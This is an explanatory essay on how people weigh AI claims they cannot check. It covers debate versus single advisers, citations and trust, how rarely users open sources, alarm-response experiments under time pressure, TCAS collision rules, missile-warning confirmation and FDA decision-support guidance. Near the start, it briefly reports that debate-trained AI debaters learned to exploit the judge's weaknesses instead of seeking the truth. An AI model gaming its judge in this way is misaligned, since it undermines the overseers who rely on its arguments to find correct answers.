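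Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

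Two later experiments measured how often human judges were right before and after hearing the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments and did not give the debaters a hidden text.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
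|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People did better with an opponent in both experiments, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

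A serious objection to debate is that debaters may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of finding the truth. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In their own tests with panels of similar AI judges, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

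Verified quotations can also mislead, because an exact match shows only that the words are in the text. Someone could quote the airline expert's "Weather, I understand" and leave out the complaint about labour that followed. An opponent can supply the missing words if it notices the omission and has room to reply.

The opponent's silence is also evidence, for the reason Grossman and Milgrom gave. The opponent has read the record and would gain by objecting if it found a problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fridge was too warm at some point, and the opponent would find a warm reading 90% of the time if there was one. If it finds none, the probability that the fridge stayed cold rises from 50% to 91%. But this holds only if the opponent has the whole record. In the Pilsudski archive, an opponent given the same 20 documents as the research assistant could not have quoted from the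 other 4,752, so it would have needed to run its own search.

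## How people weigh claims they have not checked

Most users decide whether to believe a claim after reading only the claim and perhaps a few links beside it. They never see an audit or a second AI system's objections.

Researchers measure how people weigh unchecked claims in three ways. *Stated trust* is how far people say they trust a system, usually on a scale up to 7 or 10. *Acceptance* is the share of claims they accept. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting true claims and rejecting false ones. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how many times people follow an AI's predictions. But that count also rises when people follow a wrong prediction.

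Let *p* be the share of claims that are true, *t* the share of true claims a reader accepts, and *f* the share of false claims the reader accepts. Then

acceptance = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

right decisions = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

Anything that makes people more willing to believe tends to raise both *t* and *f*. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and a reader accepts 72 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones. That is 76 claims accepted and 88 judged correctly. If a more persuasive display leads the reader to accept 78 true claims and 14 false ones, the number accepted rises to 92, but the number judged correctly falls to 84. The reader may well also report more trust in the system.

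People's stated trust in a source can also differ from how readily they accept its claims. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as prone to hallucination and weak at mathematics, and trusted human experts more. They still relied more on the AI because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously.

### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations led to pages that a web search had found for that answer, and for others, to pages found for somebody else's question. The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

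According to the paper's summary, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised the rating by 0.39 points, while random ones raised it by only about 0.13, an increase that may be due to chance. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers. Random and relevant citations looked identical in the other 90%, so much of the gap between their effects probably reflects differences between the groups of participants.

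Participants who looked at the addresses trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues think this is because doubters looked more often, not because looking lowered their trust. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. If an irrelevant address had shaken participants' trust in the chatbot, one would expect them to rate later answers lower after looking at a random citation, but they did not, which supports this reading. However, the experiment did not randomly assign people to look, and an irrelevant address may still have lowered the rating of the answer it came with. The experiment also provides little evidence about reading sources, because a "check" only meant seeing the address.

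A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Everyone read the same text, with or without links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. In seven of the answers, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which did not significantly change trust. Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each page, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed the bad links. The other links in those answers still worked, so the result may not hold for answers whose references are all invented.

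Citations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when the question has a definite answer and the source is there to read. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, some of them wrong. Explanations from the AI made people rely more on its answers, right or wrong, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

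### How often people open sources

In ordinary use, people rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 12,593 searches for which Google produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The summaries may not have caused all of that difference, since Google shows them more often for long searches and questions. Pew may also have misclassified some clicks, because it repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries and recorded at most three sources for each.

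People open more sources when a task requires them, though still not many. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short essay using an AI search assistant and to cite at least four sources. Each participant used one of four layouts. These are averages per person:

| Layout | Citations the AI showed | Citations in the essay | Times they opened a source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
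| List that opens on request | 26.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Card that pops up under the mouse | 26.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| List after each answer | 25.7 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Sidebar next to the text | 26.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

In every layout, the average participant cited sources more often than they opened them. Many had seen only the title, the website's name and a short extract. The layout did not significantly affect how much they trusted the assistant.

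People seldom open a source page or ask the chatbot for its evidence, though asking takes less effort. In a study described in Technion's *Who says that's true?*, almost no participants challenged the chatbot or asked why it had chosen its sources.

### An experiment with three checking aids

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured trust, acceptance and right decisions together. They gave 162 people a table of answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 70% of the answers were correct. The researchers had deliberately made the rest wrong and edited them to match the correct ones in style and detail.

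One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. A third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Right decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
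| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The fourth and fifth rows follow from the two formulas. With *p* = 0.7, acceptance minus right decisions equals 0.3 × (2*f* − 1). For the group with explanations, this is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *f* is about 0.6, meaning these participants caught only about 40% of the wrong answers.

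The explanation saved 45% of the time, and the differences in right decisions were small enough to be due to chance. But the three groups made different mistakes, which the number of right decisions doesn't show. People with the explanation accepted nearly everything, which works fairly well when 70% of the answers are right. About 21% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 11% for people with the full article and 9% for people with the paragraphs.

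The explanations raised participants' trust in the answers, though participants trusted the explanations themselves no more than the article or the paragraphs. The effect on acceptance was strongest for lists and summaries. For short facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. A real grounding check would probably have misled people less than these explanations did. The researchers also left out responses from people who had not opened the aid, so the figures describe only readers who look at the evidence, and Pew's data suggest that few do.

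### The robot's sensors

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people had to act on readings they could not inspect, whereas participants in the animal study could read part of the source. A simulated robot entered a building first, used a camera, a microphone and a detector for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and advised its human partner whether to put on protective gear. In the game, anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died. The gear always worked, but the game rewarded speed.

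In the first experiment, each participant searched 24 buildings. One version of the robot was always right. Another was right 80% of the time, because its faulty camera missed dangers that could only be detected by sight, such as an armed man, and it reported those buildings as safe. Some participants heard only the conclusion, for example "I think the place is safe". Others also heard how confident the robot was, or what two or three of its sensors had picked up.

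With the faulty robot, participants who received better explanations made better choices, probably because they could learn which sensor to doubt. Someone who meets a gunman after hearing that the camera saw none has reason to doubt the camera, while someone who heard only "safe" learns that the robot can be wrong, but not when. People rated the perfect robot higher than the faulty one but did not necessarily make better choices with it, so some must have overruled advice that was always right.

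The second experiment used 45 buildings and a robot that learned from its mistakes. People followed its advice more, and chose correctly more often, when it explained both its decision and what it had learned, but not when it explained only the decision. The increase came mainly from people following advice to go in without gear. Acceptance and appropriate reliance therefore rose together, unlike in the animal study.

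Participants who chose correctly more often also rated the robot as kinder and more principled. Its readings followed a script, so participants with the same version differed in their results only because of their own choices. In the first experiment, each additional correct choice was associated with ratings about 0.13 points higher for benevolence and 0.08 points higher for integrity on a 7-point scale. Too few people completed the questions about ability for a clear effect to show. Gurney and colleagues think people credited the robot with their own success. However, outcomes were not randomly assigned, so attentive participants may have both chosen better and liked the robot more. If Gurney and colleagues are right, someone who has acted on several unchecked claims without harm may come to trust their source more than its accuracy warrants.

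### Displays that help

Of the displays tested on users, showing the relevant passage has some of the best evidence. In the animal study, it cut the time per judgement by 28% compared with the full article, and readers caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected 16% of the right answers, perhaps because the three paragraphs did not always contain the necessary detail. A link from each passage to the full document would help readers find it. If an answer has many sources, their position on the screen matters too. In He and Liu's study, a language model rated participants' essays as better argued with the sidebar than with the list that opened on request as the number of citations grew, but the sidebar group did worse when there were few citations.

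Showing disagreement also helps. Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and blind people found more errors in image descriptions when they were told where several models differed. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study contained a contradiction, so highlighting contradictions would not have flagged the other nine.

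Highlighting can also lower trust in a whole answer. Li and Aral coloured statements green if a search found similar content and orange if it found conflicting content or none. The colours lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. Some of that fall may be justified, because an answer with conflicting evidence deserves less trust. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they still believed the green statements.

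The evidence for labeling inferences separately from observations is less direct. The closest thing to a test is the robot that reported its sensor readings as well as its conclusion. Basu's labels for tool output and inference make the same distinction in text, but Basu tested them on simulated responses without human readers.

Designers can also require people to think before they accept an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance, and a 2023 study in which explanations helped when they showed where the AI might fail. People may not like such designs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so asking users which display they trusted would have led a company to choose the wrong one.

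A compulsory approval step does not guarantee that anyone checks. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reviewing scientific literature that stops at several points until the researcher approves its work. After about 15 minutes with it, 63 users rated how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking, and 35% chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who expected to save more time tended to give higher ratings. The survey did not record whether users had checked anything.

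### When not checking is reasonable

Someone who wants to know a film star's height loses almost nothing by believing a wrong answer, so opening a source is not worth the time. Checking is worthwhile only when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. Many searches do not meet this test, so Pew's figure of 1% is not proof of carelessness. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants who had doubts looked at citations more often, which is largely consistent with this rule.

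However, the rule works only if the reader can reasonably estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer or ignoring a right one wastes five minutes, and that a check takes 30 seconds. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, a check is worth up to 90 seconds. A reader who thinks the chance is 95% will value the check at only 15 seconds and skip it. The model's explanations in the animal study seem to have caused similar overconfidence, since they raised trust in the answers without making them more accurate.

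Checks can also take less time than they seem to. The animal study's figures imply that, for 100 answers, reading the paragraphs instead of the explanations would take about 13 more minutes and lead people to reject about 22 more answers. If each rejected answer takes a minute to look up again, the total is about 35 extra minutes. People would also accept about 12 fewer wrong answers, so reading the paragraphs is the better choice if avoiding an error is worth more than about three minutes of work, as it would be in a medical database.

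When someone skips a check, the mistake may harm other people. Islam and colleagues worry that unverified AI summaries will enter the scientific literature, where later reviews will build on them. Skipping the check saves the author time and may be rational for them, but it may still do more harm than good overall because the errors affect readers who never saw the sources.

A user who can't check every claim can check a few at random. In the five-minute example, checking one answer in ten would take an average of three seconds per answer. If 30% of the answers were wrong, ten random checks would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

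## Deciding before there is time to check

Some reports call for a decision within seconds. Delay may then be the biggest drawback of checking, and the user has no time to work out whether a check is worth the delay. Psychologists have studied how people in this position respond to alarms and, more recently, to AI advice. Aviation, missile warning and medicine have rules that settle part of the decision in advance.

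### An alarm with five seconds to answer

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system inspected each container of the finished product and showed a green light if the quality seemed right and a red light if it did not. Participants had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass. Meanwhile, they earned points on a second task, calculating and ordering supplies of chemicals.

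The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues changed only how many containers were faulty, and this alone produced five very different alarms:

| Containers that were faulty | Red lights that were right | Green lights that were right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
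| 81% | 90% | 41% |

The second column is the alarm's predictive value. Each participant worked with one of the five versions, practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then saw the true figures.

In the first experiment, 56 students had to decide from the lights alone. A right decision earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so missing a fault lost as many points as reworking a good container. With equal penalties, the best policy is *all-or-nothing responding*, which means obeying every alarm if more than half are true and ignoring every alarm if fewer than half are. Earlier studies had found that many people instead use *probability matching*, in which they respond to about 30% of alarms if 30% are true.

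If 30% of alarms are true, someone with no other information makes the right decision 70% of the time by ignoring them all. Matching, which here means responding to 30% of alarms, gives the right decision only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), because the person can't tell which alarms are true and has to choose at random.

Of the 21 participants whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to at least 90% of them. Of the 35 whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored at least 90%, 3 responded to at least 90%, and 16 fell in between. Those in between responded even more often than they would have by matching their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. When 30% of alarms were true, they responded to 47% on average, which would make about 51% of their decisions right, barely better than chance.

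Psychologists call ignoring an alarm after many false ones the *cry-wolf effect*, and usually treat it as a danger. In this experiment it was a reasonable choice, and it left people more time for the ordering task. But that conclusion depends on a missed fault and a needless rework being equally bad. If a missed fault were ten times as bad, obeying would be better whenever more than 1 alarm in 11 was true, so someone whose alarms were 30% true should obey them all. Matching is not the best policy in either case.

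People were slower to stop trusting an unreliable green light. In the last group, 59% of green lights were wrong, so the best policy was to rework the containers that got a green light too. Only two of the ten participants did so consistently.

### When the raw data are a click away

In the second experiment, 80 students could look at the data behind the light. They had to start the check within the same five seconds, but could then take as long as they needed. A check always revealed the truth, but it took about eight seconds in all, and the students could not order chemicals during that time.

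This nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, nobody ignored 90% of them, and only two people ignored more than half. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one whose alarms were 90% true, where people mostly obeyed without checking. As a result, people with less reliable alarms made better decisions. They were right after 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared with 82% when 70% were true.

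In a study by Manzey and colleagues, people skipped many checks when an alarm had a 90% chance of being true, but kept checking when the chance was only 10%. The researchers had expected them to check most at 50%, where they were least certain, and to skip the check at both extremes. The risk of a mistake without a check was the same at 10% and 90%, and so was the penalty. People were apparently more willing to risk needless rework than a missed fault.

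When only 10% of alarms were true, checking also lost more points than it gained. Ignoring such an alarm earned 1.6 points on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2), so a check, which guaranteed 2 points, gained only 0.4. Eight seconds of ordering chemicals earned a little over 1 point at the pace of the first experiment. Checking was clearly worthwhile only when about half the alarms were true, because it then gained 2 points. The three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

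In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016), 72 students decided, with a system's advice, whether a blurry image contained the number 3. They could give up 2 points to look at the image again. Half were told that the task was cancer screening and half that it was sorting two types of tissue, with the same points at stake. The cancer group checked more often, though the difference came from people whose system was prone to false alarms. They may have had something other than the points in mind when they decided whether to check.

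### Longer checks and busier people

In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect two measurements instead of one, which lengthened a check from about 8 seconds to about 14. By the same calculation, a check now took time worth about 2 points and would barely raise the score even when half the alarms were true. The students checked slightly less but otherwise behaved as before. Only 3 of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

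The fourth experiment, also with 60 students, kept a single measurement but added a third task, in which participants opened and closed valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. This changed their behaviour much more than the longer check had. These were the most common responses to an alarm in each experiment:

| Alarms that were true | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | Extra task |
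|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | About evenly split | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Obey | Check | Check | Obey |
| 90% | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey |

Busy participants also trusted green lights more. When 93% of green lights were right, people in the second experiment checked about 40% of them, and people with the extra task about 9%. These choices were mostly better in terms of points, because the extra task made participants' time more valuable. In a real plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a needless rework, the same choices could be dangerous.

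A designer who wants people to check should therefore consider what else those people have to do at least as much as how long the check takes. More detailed alarms may not make up for a difficult check. Where no other information is available, Manzey and colleagues recommend alarms that indicate how likely a fault is. But in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey tested such alarms with raw data that were harder to access and found no benefit over a plain red or green light.

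In the laboratory experiments, responding to an alarm took one click, while shutting down a real process may take hours of work, so the results may overstate how readily people obey alarms. The raw data in the experiments were also always right, and operators can seldom assume that in real work.

### AI advice against the clock

Unlike an alarm, which gives one of two signals, AI advice can be a number that a person may follow only partway. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. For half the images, a ten-second countdown ran, and the image blurred when most of the time had passed.

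They measured agreement with the AI as

|final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the person's unaided estimate. Someone who first estimated 30%, saw the AI's 50% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. A score of 0 means that the person kept the first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.005).

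Some of that rise may not come from reliance on the AI. A person who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different estimate two weeks later would still score above zero, and estimates probably vary more when people are hurried.

In a further analysis of the experiment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted how often wrong advice led someone to abandon a right answer. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test. People abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but this difference may be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much.

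Average error under the countdown was 15.3 percentage points without the AI and 12.2 with it, which was lower than the 13.6 people averaged alone with no time limit. Relying on the AI was therefore not clearly a mistake, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone did the unaided round first.

Time pressure did more harm in an experiment reported in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024). The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance. They made a first judgement, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about half the reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

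When the AI's verdict came with a written explanation, the deadline made people less likely both to accept correct advice that contradicted them and to reject wrong advice. Time pressure therefore did not simply make them more trusting. ChatGPT wrote the explanations and could produce one for either verdict, so the explanations gave a hurried reader little help in telling good advice from bad. The results without explanations were weaker and less consistent.

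The 30-second limit matched the average time participants had taken per review without a limit, but with it they used only 20 seconds on average. Haduong and Smith attribute the errors to rushing. If they are right, a visible countdown may do harm even when people have enough time.

Whether people see the advice before or after the data also matters. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the automatic advice came first, the shorter time harmed performance about as much as it did for people working without help. When the advice came after people had looked for themselves, the shorter time did no measurable harm. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) also reports that people under time pressure were faster but followed wrong advice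 more often when the advice came first. In most of Rieger and Manzey's comparisons, however, people using the system did worse than the system alone.

On longer tasks, people can rely on an AI in many ways besides accepting an answer, so measuring reliance requires a different method. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 software developers to build a web application in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. A language model estimated how many steps the work would have taken without AI. If a job took 6 steps with AI and would have taken 10 without, the score is (10 − 6) / 10, or 0.4. The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four. Two more familiar measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and how mentally demanding they found the work, did not differ significantly between the two time limits.

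This is weak evidence that deadlines increase reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed so from earlier research and used the deadline to test whether their score would detect the increase. Rosbach and colleagues point out that earlier research is divided, with some studies finding less reliance under time pressure.

### Without anything to look at

The people in these studies of AI advice could all see the tissue, luggage, review or code. A user who can't see the record has no first estimate to adjust. That user also can't look at the record before reading the advice, which is the remedy Rieger and Manzey's results suggest.

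The first alarm experiment is closer to the situation of users who cannot see the data. A longer deadline would have changed little in that experiment, because people had nothing to examine except the light and their knowledge of how often it was right. Time does matter to users without access if they could get evidence later, for example by phoning the airline, asking a sighted passer-by or waiting for a second sensor. A deadline that rules out these checks moves them from the situation in the second experiment to the situation in the first.

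Participants in the first alarm experiment practised on 100 containers and saw the exact error rates. But users of an AI assistant rarely know its predictive value for the kind of report in front of them, so they can't tell whether to obey or ignore it.

Manzey and colleagues draw two practical conclusions about alarms that nobody can check. If most of them are true, people will obey nearly all of them anyway, so designers may as well automate the response. If most are false but ignoring a true one would be disastrous, operators should have binding orders to respond every time. Their example of such an order comes from the cockpit.

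### Commands that pilots must follow

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their signals. If two aircraft come dangerously close, the units on board coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews have seconds to respond, often without seeing the other aircraft.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Their onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, while the cargo plane's TCAS issued a command to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, and both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know what the two systems had commanded. International rules now state clearly that pilots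 must follow a TCAS command at once, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The rule can be justified even if most commands are unnecessary. Many aircraft that receive one would have missed each other anyway, but a needless climb does little harm. If a collision is a million times as bad, obeying is worthwhile whenever more than about one command in a million prevents a collision, provided that obeying never causes one. The record that justifies the rule must therefore cover what happens when crews obey, including when the command was unnecessary. Engineers can build much of that record by simulating huge numbers of encounters. The justification also assumes that both crews comply, since the aircraft at Überlingen collided because one crew obeyed its command while the other disobeyed.

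A language model could meet this standard for a narrow enough task. TCAS works from a few measurements, chooses from a short list of commands and runs software that rarely changes, while a general assistant accepts any question and may change whenever its developer updates the model. A developer could keep the model's version fixed, limit its output to "stop" or "no warning", and test it. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases, the developer would need about 300,000 representative tests without a failure. If two such systems had to act together, they would also need a fixed protocol to make their commands compatible, as TCAS has.

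A blind pedestrian using a camera assistant needs "clear" to be far more reliable than "stop". Obeying a false "stop" wastes a few seconds, so the warning is worth following even from an assistant with a modest record, but crossing on a false "clear" can be fatal. If that is a million times as bad as a needless wait, "clear" would have to be wrong less than once in a million times, which would take about three million tests to establish. The pedestrian could reasonably decide in advance to obey every "stop" and never to cross on "clear" alone.

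### Two kinds of sensor

A missile-warning officer faces the opposite risk, because acting on a false report could start a nuclear war. US practice is therefore to seek confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a requirement known as *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radar later detects the missile in flight.

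In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and ground radar did not confirm it. The satellites' sensors had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as engine heat. Sunlight on clouds doesn't produce a false radar echo, so a different kind of sensor is a better check than a second satellite.

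With such a rare event, even two independent reports may leave a great deal of doubt. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and that each kind of sensor would detect 99% of attacks and raises a false report on one day in 1,000. The probability of an attack would be:

| Reports | Probability of an attack |
|---|---:|
| One sensor | 0.1% |
| Both, with independent errors | 49% |
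| Both, if a shared fault also triggers them together on one day in 10,000 | 1% |

The record that justifies the rule therefore has to include how often the two kinds of sensor are wrong together, which can't be worked out from separate records for each, however good. A shared fault can also arise outside the sensors. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers discovered the error by checking the sensors themselves, which had detected nothing.

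A language model that read both feeds and wrote a summary could introduce the same weakness. If it wrongly reported an attack, the officer would read in a single sentence that satellites and radar agreed. A second language model reading the satellite feed would not count as a second kind of sensor. A model could still help within one channel, for instance by interpreting radar signals, if the other channel reached the officer without passing through the model.

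Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning takes time, because radar detects a missile later than satellites do. The rule can work because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the radar report still comes before the decision has to be made. TCAS pilots don't have time to wait for confirmation, but they don't need it because a mistaken climb does little harm.

### Advice that a doctor has time to review

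American medical-device law takes a third approach, which depends on whether the user can check. Since 2016, it has not counted some software that advises health professionals as a medical device, so that software does not need oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The FDA issued this guidance, which is not binding by itself, on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month.

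According to a transcript of the document, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

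The first criterion excludes an AI that reads X-rays, however well its output is explained. The fourth is about access, and the FDA considers time when applying it. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), explains that the agency used to discuss time-critical decisions under the third criterion but now does so under the fourth. The FDA holds that software for such decisions might not allow an independent review. According to the training organisation CITI Program, this is because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. The National Law Review adds that the agency also considers how automated the software is.

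The guidance does not define "time-critical", but one of its examples suggests what the term means. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, the agency would still oversee it.

Software that fails the fourth criterion is not banned, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective before doctors use it. It makes sense for the regulator to check in advance when doctors don't have time to review the evidence themselves. This reasoning holds whether or not people rely more on AI under time pressure, which is disputed.

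For software within the exemption, the doctor's review replaces much of that record, but the doctor still needs to know when to doubt the software. According to CITI Program, the FDA therefore recommends that the software or its label state which patients it is for, how its developers tested it and its known limitations. The output should also flag missing or unusual patient data.

For a recommendation that isn't urgent, a language model could satisfy the fourth criterion by displaying the patient's test results next to the relevant guideline passage. If the model only supplies a fluent explanation, the doctor is in the same position as Haduong and Smith's participants. For an urgent recommendation, the model would need a record as a device, showing what share of a fixed version's warnings are true in a defined group of patients.

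The FDA's rule distinguishes urgent decisions from others but doesn't account for workload. In the alarm experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that people skipped checks when they were busy, even though the time allowed for each decision had not changed. A doctor with 40 patients may have a week to review a recommendation and still not open the guideline. A manufacturer could test for this by giving doctors simulated patients and a normal day's workload, including some wrong recommendations, and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch.
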